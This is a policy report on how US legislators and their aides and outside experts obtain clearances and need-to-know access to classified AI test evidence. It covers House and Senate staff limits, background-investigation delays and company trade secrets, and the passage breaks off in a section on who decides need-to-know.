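# Clearing staff and technical experts to help overseers interpret sensitive evidence

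## Clearance, need-to-know and the people around an overseer

An overseer is a person or body with authority to check a government agency or a company, such as a legislator, committee, court, inspector or regulator. Much of the evidence that overseers in the United States have to judge is secret, and much is technical, so they rely on aides and outside specialists to interpret it. Those helpers need permission to see the evidence. The agency or company that holds it, called the custodian, usually has a large say in who gets permission, even when the overseer wants to check the custodian's own conduct.

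A dispute over one AI test shows why technical experts matter to overseers. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a much milder account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A specialist with the test records could probably tell which account was right by checking what access the model had at the start, how many attempts it made, whether people steered it and what the testers counted as success,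 which most legislators would not know to ask about.

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives goes to read the classified report on such a test. One of her aides used to test AI models professionally, but he works in her personal office, and House personal staff are not allowed to hold approval for the most closely guarded intelligence material. If the report contains any, he cannot read it with her. If the House intelligence committee holds the report and she is not a member of that committee, it also decides whether she may bring a cleared aide and whether she may take notes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Without an expert to help her, she may not be able to tell whether the test was sound, even after reading the whole report.

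Aides sometimes receive classified information. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their recent models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). But in a briefing, staff hear the company's own account, which is very different from examining the test records.

Who has access matters more as AI testing becomes classified. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian AI-testing unit, published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and any aide could read it. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.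 In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked them to let it keep publishing as far as possible.

### What the terms mean

Presidents set most of the rules on secrecy by executive order. The main one is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama. It still defines the classification rules, as the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, noted in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Officials choose among three levels according to the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak:

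- Confidential, for damage to national security
- Secret, for serious damage
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage

Some material carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence material, typically about sources and methods, that requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. A special access program is a set of classified information with stricter access rules than its level normally requires. Unless the president authorizes others, only six senior officials and their principal deputies can create one, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

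That limit can apply to overseers too. ISOO has a right of access to special access programs so that it can supervise them, but an agency head may restrict that access to ISOO's director and one other employee. For extraordinarily sensitive programs, the agency head may restrict it to the director alone, who must then judge the program without any staff.

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. It does not by itself give access to any particular document. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), and that count includes people who did not yet need to see anything classified. To read a specific document, a cleared person must also have a need-to-know, which is a separate decision that their work requires that information.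 They must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement, a promise not to pass classified information to anyone without authorization. A read-in is the briefing and signed agreement that give a person access to a particular body of secret information.

### Why members of Congress need no clearance

The Constitution lists the qualifications for serving in Congress, so adding a clearance to them would take an amendment. By tradition, people who hold constitutional offices count as trustworthy enough to see classified information. Federal law also exempts members of Congress from needing a clearance, along with the president, the vice president, Supreme Court justices and federal judges whom the president appoints.

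There is also a practical argument for exempting members of Congress from clearances. Executive agencies carry out the investigations and decide who passes, so if members needed clearances, those agencies could in effect choose their own overseers. The argument also applies to congressional staff, though somewhat less strongly, but they generally need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement before they can see classified information. Federal judges likewise don't need clearances, but the staff of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests for intelligence surveillance, do.

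The exemption covers only eligibility. Members of Congress must still have a need-to-know, and ISOO has long held that agencies give them what they need for their legislative work. A member might need information, for example, because they sit on the committee that oversees a program. Before seeing any classified information, every House member and employee must swear not to disclose it. Senators take no such oath, though their cleared staff must sign nondisclosure agreements.

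### The gates, in order

Before getting access, an aide or specialist normally needs a sponsor, an investigation, favorable decisions on eligibility and need-to-know, and a read-in.

Nobody can apply for a clearance themselves. An office that needs the person's help must sponsor them and make the request. A House member writes to the House Sergeant at Arms, and a senator writes to the Director of Senate Security. For committee staff, the request must come from the committee's chair. Both chambers cap the number of cleared aides in each member's office. An outside specialist needs an agency or a congressional office to take them on, perhaps as a consultant or contractor. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) covers experts and consultants to an agency on the same terms as its employees, and forbids agencies to request clearances beyond their actual requirements. A university researcher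 who could spot the flaw in a classified AI test therefore can't begin the clearance process unless an office engages them.

The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, and investigators check it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, conducts about 95 percent of background investigations for the executive branch. At least 21 agencies have authority to do some or all of their own.

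Federal employees, never contractors, then decide whether the person is eligible by weighing what the investigators found against 13 guidelines, which cover subjects such as foreign influence, money problems and drug use. The sponsoring agency generally decides for its own staff and contractors. When the sponsor is a congressional office, an executive agency still decides, so an aide who will be scrutinizing the executive branch needs that branch's approval first.

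An applicant who receives a clearance is eligible to see classified information but may still not be given any, because access also requires a need to know. Under the White House's 1995 order, an authorized holder of the information decides whether that need exists and must challenge any request that does not look well-founded. The White House's 2009 order places the decision "within the executive branch". Congressional rules give it to the congressional office concerned, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). While the two branches disagree, the agency that holds the document is in the stronger position.

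The read-in depends on the material. For ordinary classified information, it is a security briefing and a signature on Standard Form 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement. The Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Security Briefing* describes the form as a contract between the cleared employee and the US government. In Congress, each chamber's security office arranges the briefing, and aides may not see classified material until they have had it.

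Admission to SCI and special access programs involves more formal steps. The U.S. Army has newcomers state aloud that they understand their responsibility to protect the information, then sign a document in front of a witness. The head of the agency that created a special access program sets its admission procedures, though the Director of National Intelligence sets them for most intelligence programs. A person with a Top Secret clearance and a good reason to see the evidence can therefore still need the program owner's permission.

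When the government needs a specialist only briefly, an agency can grant eligibility for a single project, with a fixed end date and access only to information about that project. The specialist must still meet the usual investigative standards. Clearances generally go to US citizens, but an agency with compelling reasons can give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project if investigators can adequately check the previous ten years of the person's life. That exception could matter in AI, where many leading specialists come from abroad. The agency decides whether to grant it, and an overseer cannot insist on it.

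Under these rules, a congressional office controls little beyond which aide it puts forward, and its chamber limits that choice. The rest depends mostly on the executive branch.

### State secrets and company secrets

Clearances concern the government's secrets. Much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies, and a different set of rules protects it.

The two kinds of evidence that matter most here, model weights and evaluation logs, require different skills to examine. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's code, determine how an AI model behaves. Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run it without the company's permission or safeguards if they also have the code and enough computing power. An evaluation log is the record of an AI test. It can include the prompts, the model's outputs, its use of tools such as a web browser or a command line,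 its scores and sometimes its written reasoning. The part of a log that records a single run is a transcript.

Under the White House's 2009 order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trained for its own business and keeps on its own servers do not normally meet that condition, and neither do the logs of its internal tests. The company usually protects this information through contracts, such as nondisclosure agreements with employees and outside testers, and through trade-secret law, which covers valuable business information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

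A government clearance therefore does not give anyone a right to see a company's weights or logs. The company may turn away an aide who has a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval, and admit a foreign academic who has never held a clearance. A congressional committee can subpoena a company's records whether or not the committee's staff hold clearances.

When the government tests a company's model, the evidence can contain both state secrets and company secrets. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), sets up a classified testing process. It also calls for a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.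 The test questions and results may then be state secrets, while the weights remain the company's secret. An outside specialist who wanted to check the whole test could need a clearance to see the questions and results, and permission under the company's terms to see the weights. The engineers who built the model may not see the government's assessments, since the order has officials share them with developers only "as appropriate".

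The line between the two is not always clear. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something more. An agency could therefore classify a batch of transcripts from its own tests even though each one looks harmless. It is less clear whether an agency could classify a copy of the weights that a company supplied for testing. The government might control that copy without owning it, and the 2009 order has no specific provision on AI models.

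The government may soon receive more company secrets through the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. Companies that join may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public cannot easily assess the terms on which officials and outside specialists could see that material. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

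## Which congressional aides can be put forward for a clearance

Congress's own rules determine which aides an office can put forward for a clearance, and those rules exclude some of the people who could help most with classified evidence about AI.

The House and the Senate each have a security office with its own manual. In its May 2026 report, the Congressional Research Service summarized the House manual dated October 2017 and the Senate manual dated November 2020. The summary may therefore miss later changes, and it probably misses an important one.

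### Personal aides

A House member chooses which posts in her office need a clearance, but she can have no more than two cleared aides. The highest clearance she can request for them is Top Secret, because the House bars personal staff from access to SCI. House staff also can't get interim clearances, which let some executive branch employees see classified material before their investigations are complete. If a member is retiring, the House stops processing requests from her office in the last year of her term.

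Senators have more places to fill. Each can have two cleared aides, a cleared system administrator, and one fellow or detailee (an employee on loan) from the executive branch who already holds a clearance there. A senator can have a third cleared aide if they sit on one of these panels:

- the Armed Services Committee
- the Foreign Relations Committee
- the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee
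- the Appropriations subcommittees for defense and for foreign operations

The Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that houses CAISI, is not on the list. A senator who needs more cleared aides can ask the majority or minority leader for a waiver. According to POGO, leaders grant waivers only in exceptional circumstances, for a fixed period and a specific purpose.

Both chambers aim to keep staff clearances to "the absolute minimum required" for official business. They allot clearances by office and committee, and neither reserves any for technical specialists.

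### Committee staff

Committee staff and party leaders' staff can hold SCI approval. A committee's chair decides which of its posts need clearances and makes the requests. The chair comes from the majority party, so a minority member who wants a cleared AI specialist on the committee's staff needs a chair from the other party to send the letter requesting the clearance. POGO found that in the Senate, the chair and the committee's senior minority member decide with the intelligence agencies which staff get access to SCI and special access programs.

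An office can't get around the limits by sharing an aide with a committee, because both chambers treat shared aides as personal staff. In the House, that means a shared aide cannot hold SCI approval, even if the committee work requires it.

In October 2004 the Senate voted 79 to 6 to let each member of its Intelligence Committee choose one committee employee as a personal representative. Under the text, which POGO reprinted, these aides have the same access to the committee's records as its other staff, as determined by the chairman and vice chairman. Members of the House intelligence committee have asked for similar help without success. They depend on staff whose clearances the chair requests, and may have no cleared aide who works mainly for them.

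Under the House Armed Services Committee's current rules, each member can designate one personal aide, plus an alternate, to see classified material that the committee holds. Fellows can fill these roles. Designated aides need a Top Secret clearance and a need-to-know, and the House's bar on SCI still applies to them.

### Fellows, consultants and contractors

Specialists can get a clearance without joining the permanent staff. The House's clearance rules cover fellows, detailees, consultants and contractors whose duties require classified access. The Senate lets consultants, fellows and contractors see classified material if they meet the same security requirements as its employees.

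POGO reported that applicants in the House must be on the payroll of the member or committee requesting the clearance. It is unclear how this rule applies to a fellow paid by a university or foundation. An office that wants such a fellow to read classified AI evidence should ask the House security office before making the appointment.

The Senate's extra place for an executive branch fellow or detailee could suit an AI specialist. A government model tester on loan to a senator would already be cleared and would not use up either of the office's two ordinary places. But the tester's permanent employer would be part of the branch the senator is supposed to check, and might have run the test under review. A university researcher would be more independent, but the Senate reserves no extra place for one.

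### The Senate's 2021 change

Until late 2021, senators' personal aides could not hold SCI approval either. In April 2019, only 37 of the 100 senators had access to a staff member with that approval. Fitzpatrick reported in *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* that the other senators often went without their top aides to briefings on the most sensitive subjects, such as the January 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

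Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, led the campaign to change this. In September 2019 he proposed letting each senator on the five panels listed above put forward one personal aide for SCI approval. The aide would already need a Top Secret clearance, and the agency holding the information would still decide whether the aide had a need to know. Murphy withdrew the proposal and later told Fitzpatrick that Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, had opposed it without explaining why. McConnell's staff did not respond to a request for comment. Mandy Smithberger of POGO, who supported the change, argued that party leaders had little to gain from giving ordinary members more power, since the leaders' own aides already had access.

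In November 2021 Chuck Schumer, who had replaced McConnell as majority leader, told Democratic senators at a lunch that every senator could now have one aide with a Top Secret clearance plus approval for SCI (TS/SCI). Murphy's 2019 proposal had covered only senators on certain panels. The new clearance would be in addition to existing allocations, according to The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021), which relayed a report by Politico. First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* reported that the change had broad support in both parties.

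The allowance is probably still in force, although a May 2026 Congressional Research Service summary does not list it. The omission is weak evidence that the Senate dropped the allowance, because the summary relies on a manual that predates Schumer's announcement by a year. The summary also lists a bar on SCI for House members' aides but none for senators' aides.

The best evidence that the allowance still exists is the American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* (2026), which describes it in the present tense. The institute is an advocacy group that was urging the House to copy the Senate, so it had an interest in the Senate's example. But it was writing for the congressional committees that fund both chambers, which could easily have spotted a mistake. Its executive director, Daniel Schuman, also co-wrote POGO's 2020 guide,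 which described the old bar.

Outsiders can't easily tell which Senate aides can be put forward for a clearance, because the Senate can change these limits without a vote. Under the resolution reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 106th Congress*, the director of Senate Security can set policies with the approval of the Secretary of the Senate, after consulting the two senior members of the Rules Committee.

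Some senators may not have a cleared aide who can help with this material, although the American Governance Institute concludes that every senator does. A senator may not have chosen an aide, or the chosen aide may still be waiting for a clearance decision. A cleared aide may also be an expert on the Middle East who has never read an evaluation log.

### How many aides hold clearances

Public data on how many congressional staff hold clearances are old and incomplete. In 1978, 431 staff held compartmented clearances, the equivalent of today's SCI approval, and another 591 held Secret or Top Secret clearances. These figures include staff at agencies that support Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government. They come from letters between the House speaker and the CIA director, who agreed to change the number of personal aides with clearances as part of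 a government-wide effort to reduce clearances.

The latest figures for the Senate are from April 2019, when 637 of its staff held clearances, 284 at Top Secret/SCI and 353 at Secret or Top Secret. The Senate alone had about two-thirds as many people with SCI approval as all of Congress and its support agencies had in 1978. Yet 63 senators had no one with SCI approval to help them, because the cleared staff worked mostly for leaders and a few committees.

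No public count of cleared aides exists for the House. Its rules imply a maximum of 870 cleared personal aides for its 435 voting members. The House security office keeps a list of cleared staff, so it could publish a total without naming anyone. In 2019 Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed an amendment calling for annual public figures on clearances in Congress, like those the law then required for the executive branch, but it never got a vote. The House requested an unclassified report on how long its staff wait for clearances. According to the American Governance Institute, the House Sergeant at Arms produced the report but then marked it as controlled information, which limited its release.

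Without current figures, nobody outside Congress can tell how many offices have used their places or how many members have no cleared aide. Even a complete count would not show how many cleared aides understand AI.

### Whether the limits are too tight

The main argument for tight limits is that each additional person with access could leak. Congressional staff have leaked secrets before, according to ClearanceJobs' *senators seek to change security clearance rules* (2021). Sean Bigley, a lawyer who specializes in clearances, told the site that, as he understood it, staff on a handful of committees do the vast majority of classified work. If so, many personal aides would rarely use SCI approval, and giving it to them would add risk for little benefit.

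In September 2026 Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, suggested a House rule requiring background checks for staff, according to Roll Call's *Background checks should be mandatory for Hill staff, Cammack says* (2026). Such worries about who works in Congress are a reason to check aides who have no clearance, but they have little bearing on whether to clear more aides, since anyone who applies for a clearance already goes through a federal investigation.

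Critics of the limits argue that members need their own experts to challenge what officials tell them. Smithberger told Fitzpatrick that an expert aide in the room would help a member judge whether a briefing was accurate. Committee staff can do some of this, but they answer to the committee and serve many members. A member outside the committee may get little of their time.

Cost is not a strong objection. The agency that grants a clearance pays for it, and the investigation for Top Secret is the same as for Top Secret/SCI. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, found that a proposal similar to the Senate's change would have "no budgetary impact", according to POGO's *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*. POGO did expect the Senate security office to need some extra money to store documents and track cleared staff.

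Bigley's point about committee staff is weaker than it looks. Personal aides could not hold SCI approval for decades, so committee staff did most of the work that required it. That doesn't show how much personal aides would use the approval if they had it. The Senate has had five years of experience that could help answer that question, but it has not published any results.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit the number of cleared aides, but it less clearly justifies the House's bar on SCI, which applies even to aides who already hold Top Secret/SCI clearances from earlier government jobs or the military reserves. For example, a reservist whom the Defense Department trusts with SCI cannot use the same approval to advise a member. Letting each member name one such aide would add few new people to the system, although it would give those aides more secrets to protect.

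Two proposals would loosen the House's limits. *H. Res. 46* (2025), introduced by Representative Cory Mills, would exempt from the limit of two any aides who are members of the armed forces and hold Defense Department clearances. The exemption would apply only if the representative they work for sits on one of seven panels, including the armed services and intelligence committees. These aides could not hold a higher clearance than the office can already sponsor, so the resolution would not give them access to SCI. The House referred it to the Rules Committee in January 2025, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the House adopts it first.

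The American Governance Institute proposes a larger change. Each House member could name one personal aide to apply for SCI approval, and aides who already hold it through other work could use it in Congress. The agency with the information would still decide who needs to know it. The institute also asks for counterintelligence training for these aides.

### An AI specialist in a House office

Suppose the House member from the earlier example wants her personal aide, who used to test AI models, to help her with an SCI-level assessment of a new model's hacking abilities. If one of her two places is free, she can write to the Sergeant at Arms to request a Top Secret clearance for him. But House policy rules out SCI approval for him, even if he held it in his last job, so the request never reaches an executive agency that could judge his suitability.

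An aide's Top Secret clearance might still be useful. The member could ask the agency for a version of the assessment without the SCI. If the SCI covered only how the agency learned about the model, that version might still include the test methods and results for the aide to assess. If the test methods were themselves SCI, the agency would have to remove the details the aide needed to check.

A House member's personal aide would not become eligible for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) by splitting the job between the member's office and a committee, because the House would still treat the aide as personal staff. The aide would need to become a full-time committee employee, in a post that the chair had decided required SCI approval, and the chair would have to request that approval. If the aide already had a Top Secret clearance through the member's office, the House would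 deactivate it until someone confirmed that the new job required access.

After the move, the member could also lose the aide's help, because he would work for the committee. If she did not sit on it, he might not be free to tell her what he had read. If she did, she could use his analysis, but so could every other committee member, and the chair would have more say than she would over what he worked on.

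If the 2021 allowance still applies, a senator could put the same specialist forward for SCI approval without moving him to a committee. But each senator has only one such place and might prefer to give it to an adviser on the military or intelligence.

Mills's resolution would not solve the House member's problem, even if her aide were a reservist. The American Governance Institute's proposal would let her request go forward, and her aide would then undergo the same background investigation as any other applicant.

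## The background investigation and how long it takes

After a congressional office requests a clearance for a specialist, the executive branch handles the rest of the process. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the work. It also decides whether House and Senate staff qualify, according to DCSA's *Adjudications*.

### From the form to the decision

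The applicant first fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which covers subjects such as past jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. House staff have 30 days to finish the paperwork and must meet with the Sergeant at Arms, according to POGO. In the Senate, the security office gives the applicant the form and sends the completed form to the agency. If an outside expert works for a government contractor, the contractor first decides that the job requires access and tells the agency it works for, which then decides whether to begin the process.

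Mistakes at this stage cause delays. Investigating agencies rejected 2.9 percent of submissions between April and June 2026, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, the group of senior officials who lead the reform of federal vetting, is introducing a simpler questionnaire, but agencies collected only a few hundred of the new forms in that quarter.

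Investigators then confirm the applicant's citizenship, run a fingerprint check and search federal, state and local records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies add a polygraph test. Top Secret investigations involve much more work and are priced accordingly. In 2023, DCSA charged other agencies $420 for a typical Secret investigation and $5,410 for a Top Secret one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

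DCSA normally investigates both congressional aides and contractors' employees. Some agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, can investigate their own people. An expert the NSA hired to review a classified AI test might therefore never deal with DCSA.

After the investigation, officials called adjudicators compare the results with the 13 national guidelines. DCSA's adjudicators handle congressional staff, Defense Department consultants and contractors in the government's industrial security program. Most other agencies decide on their own employees, and an intelligence agency may decide on SCI access. Adjudicators can approve an applicant only if access is "clearly consistent" with national security interests, so an unresolved doubt tends to count against the applicant. But a past problem does not automatically lead to refusal, because adjudicators consider how recent it was, whether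 it is part of a pattern and whether anything reduces the concern.

An applicant who is denied a clearance can appeal, but the appeal usually stays inside the executive branch. When DCSA turns down a contractor's employee, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals decides the case. A three-person panel decides appeals from military and civilian staff, according to DCSA's *FAQs*. The House Sergeant at Arms can help an aide with an appeal but cannot file it for them, and courts generally do not review the outcome. After a final refusal, an employer must wait a year, half of a House member's term, before asking DCSA to reconsider.

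People who receive a clearance remain under review. DCSA used to reinvestigate them every few years, but with a few exceptions it ended that practice in June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that alerts officials to possible problems. An unresolved alert can stop an expert from joining a new contract or special access program. Contractors told DCSA in 2026 that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, ClearanceJobs reported.

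### How long it takes now

Official processing times depend on which people and cases they cover. Until recently, agencies reported an average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. In 2026 they began switching to an average of all cases, which is higher but more realistic.

The table combines the council's government-wide figures with DCSA's figures for contractors, which ClearanceJobs published in *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) in March and in another article in September. All times are in days and run from the start of the application process to the eligibility decision.

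| Applicants | Period | Cases in the average | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-wide | July–September 2025 | Fastest 90% | 109 | 220 |
| Government-wide | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 | 205 |
| Government-wide | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 | 148 |
| Government-wide | April–June 2026 (projected) | Fastest 90% | 82 | 146 |
| Contractors | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 | 227 |
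| Contractors | Reported September 2026 | All | 197 | 243 |

The government-wide figures have improved quickly, but they are still about double the council's targets of 40 days for Secret and 75 for Top Secret. They also include so many military recruits that they are a poor guide for contractors, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. In the last quarter of 2025, a Secret clearance took contractors 64 days longer than the government-wide average.

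The 16-day difference between the two contractor rows for Top Secret does not show that waits grew by that much, because the second row includes the slowest cases and the first does not. Both rows still show that contractors wait a long time. Of the 243 days, starting the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. DCSA has sped up its investigations considerably over the past year, but contractors' files now spend longer with adjudicators than with investigators.

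The slowest investigations take much longer than the averages. Between April and June 2026, Top Secret investigations took an average of 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days. These figures don't include the time taken to decide the case after the investigation.

The government-wide and contractor figures do not measure waits for congressional aides, and the House has not published its own report on those waits. An office planning to clear an aide has to guess from these figures how long it will take.

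An expert who needs SCI may still have to wait after being found eligible, because access also requires a separate nomination and read-in. At a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, LaToya Coleman, speaking for contractors, said that problems with SCI nominations had gone unresolved for more than a year.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the clearance process on its list of high-risk federal programs in 2018, partly because of delays. It has since found that the official figures understated those delays.

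GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared published statistics from April to June 2024 with agencies' records of individual cases and found errors in 36 of the 42 statistics on processing times. Most of the errors came from the way DCSA calculated its averages. It was supposed to remove the slowest tenth of cases and average the rest, but it then also removed the slowest cases at each stage, which made every stage look faster. At the General Services Administration, for example, the first stage appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36.

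DCSA used this method from 2020 to 2024, and it affected 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. As a result, much of what agencies told Congress and the public in those years understated the wait. DCSA says it corrected the method starting in October 2024, so the figures in the table should not contain this error, although the audit did not cover them.

GAO also found that agencies did not count the time applicants spent filling in and correcting the form, which could add up to 15 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, planned to start counting that time in fiscal year 2026.

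Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform program that was supposed to shorten the process, began in 2018 and depends on a computer system that is years late. Testifying for GAO before a House subcommittee, Alissa Czyz (2026, *Personnel Vetting*) said the Defense Department had expected to finish the system in 2019. Through fiscal year 2024, the department spent $2.4 billion on the system and the older ones it was meant to replace, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. It now aims to complete development in fiscal year 2027, but GAO does not consider the schedule reliable.

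Czyz also said that average times for first-time Top Secret clearances kept getting longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The council's figures show a sharp fall since then, so her description of the trend is probably out of date. The fall may not last, because the number of unfinished investigations at DCSA is growing again. Part of the growth comes from continuous vetting, where cases that required follow-up after an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

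### Faster routes

Some executive branch applicants can start work on an interim clearance, but House staff cannot, and POGO found in 2020 that Senate staff could not either. An agency could therefore bring in an expert early to defend an AI test while the aide who is supposed to question that expert waits for a final clearance decision.

The president has even more freedom and can give staff temporary clearances before their vetting is complete, which no congressional leader can do for an aide. In 2025 President Trump did this for some White House staff at the Top Secret level, calling the vetting delays "unacceptable", according to Nextgov's *Senior Democrat wants to know who in the Trump White House got Top Secret clearance without a complete background check* (2025). Representative Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, objected that skipping background checks endangered national security.

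The council estimates from incomplete agency reports that about 80 percent of new workers start before their vetting is finished, after a preliminary check that takes less than a month on average. Starting early is of little use to an expert who needs to read classified test records, because permission to start work does not by itself include permission to see them.

Someone who already has a clearance can often get through the process much faster. Agencies must generally accept each other's clearances. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes about two days to approve a transfer to another organization at the same or a lower clearance level. No reliable figure exists for the rest of the government.

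Transferring a clearance between agencies can be harder. *Federal agencies don't trust each other's security clearances* (Federal Times, 2024) reported that 17 of the 31 agencies GAO surveyed said they sometimes did not trust other agencies' vetting. GAO also found that 28 of the 31 had trouble with the computer systems involved. An office in a hurry should still look first for experts who hold a current clearance, since even a difficult transfer is likely to be quicker than a new investigation.

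An agency can also share a particular secret with people who have no clearance. In early 2018, intelligence officials wanted to warn state election officials about foreign threats, but few of the state officials had clearances. That March, the homeland security secretary told senators that only about 20 of 150 did, according to Axios' *Nielsen* (2018). The intelligence agencies held classified briefings for officials from all 50 states without waiting for the rest to be cleared. They gave those without clearances a "one-time limited read-in", as a spokesperson explained in CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*.

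The same method could get an AI expert into a classified briefing within days if the agency wanted them there. But the election officials attended to receive a warning, and nobody expected them to check the intelligence behind it. An expert judging an AI test needs time with the logs and a chance to ask follow-up questions. The agency would also choose who attended and what they heard, which is a serious weakness if the agency's own test is in dispute.

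### Citizenship and foreign contacts

Citizenship rules exclude many machine-learning specialists before an investigation can begin. A foreign researcher who has worked at an American laboratory for ten years is usually ineligible, even if they helped invent the testing method in question. A researcher who has become a US citizen can apply.

The exception for foreigners with special expertise is narrow. The White House's 1995 order limits them to a specific project and bars them from anything more highly classified than the US government is willing to release to their home country. A British specialist might therefore be able to see some of the results of a classified AI test, but a Chinese specialist almost certainly could not, however long they had lived in the United States.

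Machine learning experts who are American citizens can also have trouble getting cleared, because their field is international. Two of the 13 guidelines cover foreign influence and foreign preference, and another covers outside activities, which can include work for a foreign organization. A professor's former students in Beijing, coauthors at a Chinese state university and consulting contract in Abu Dhabi could raise concerns under several of these guidelines.

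The professor could still be cleared. Adjudicators can discount a contact with a foreign government if it came about through official US business, for example. Academic collaboration does not usually qualify, so the professor would need to show in some other way that the relationships posed little risk. Investigators would probably also need longer to check them. If so, researchers with many foreign ties are more likely than most applicants to end up in the slowest tenth of cases, which the "fastest 90 percent" figures exclude.

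An office that needs someone quickly therefore has a reason to choose a specialist with few foreign ties, who may not be the best judge of the evidence.

### Thirty days of access

Executive Order 14409 envisages 30 days of early access to a company's model, but a new Top Secret clearance takes several times that long.

Suppose a company hands over a model on September 1, 2027, and an uncleared expert begins the clearance process that day. The 30 days run out on October 1. At the average pace for contractors, the investigation would have started only ten days earlier. It would finish in late December, and the expert would receive a decision on May 1, 2028, seven months too late.

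More optimistic assumptions do not solve the problem:

- At the government-wide pace of 146 days, the decision would arrive on January 25, 2028.
- If the government met its 75-day target, it would arrive on November 15, still more than six weeks late.
- For a House aide, the 30 days allowed for the paperwork could use up the entire period.

A Secret clearance would not arrive in time either, since even the government-wide average is 82 days.

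The comparison matters most to an overseer who wants to raise concerns before the model's release. An overseer who reviews the test afterwards has more time, and an expert cleared in May could still help investigate what went wrong. But by then the company might have released the model and replaced it with a newer one, so the expert's findings could no longer affect the decision to release it.

An expert whose clearance took 243 days, the average for contractors, would have to start on January 1, 2027 to be ready on September 1. Even that might be too late, because many cases take longer than the average and the expert might still need approval for SCI. Starting early is also difficult because current rules ban agencies from requesting clearances beyond their actual requirements, which makes it hard to justify clearing someone for a test that nobody has scheduled.

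Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. A 2004 law lets presidential candidates request clearances for members of their transition teams before the election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Investigators apply their usual standards, and adjudicators decide by the day after the vote as far as practicable. Congress could give AI experts a similar head start, but the date of an important model release is much harder to predict than the date of an election, which is an argument for keeping a roster of cleared experts at all times.

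## Deciding who needs to know a particular secret

Clearing experts in advance would remove one delay, but the agency that holds the evidence could still turn them away. Suppose a committee aide with a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval asks an intelligence agency for the logs of a classified AI test. The agency can refuse if it decides that he has no need to know what they contain, either because his work does not require them or because the committee's chair can read them without him. It can do so even if it does not doubt his loyalty and finds no problem in his file. The appeals process for failed clearance applications would not help him, because he already has a clearance.

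### Who decides

According to POGO, Congress lets an aide's own office decide whether the aide needs to know a particular secret, while executive branch officials hold that the decision belongs to the agency where the information originated.

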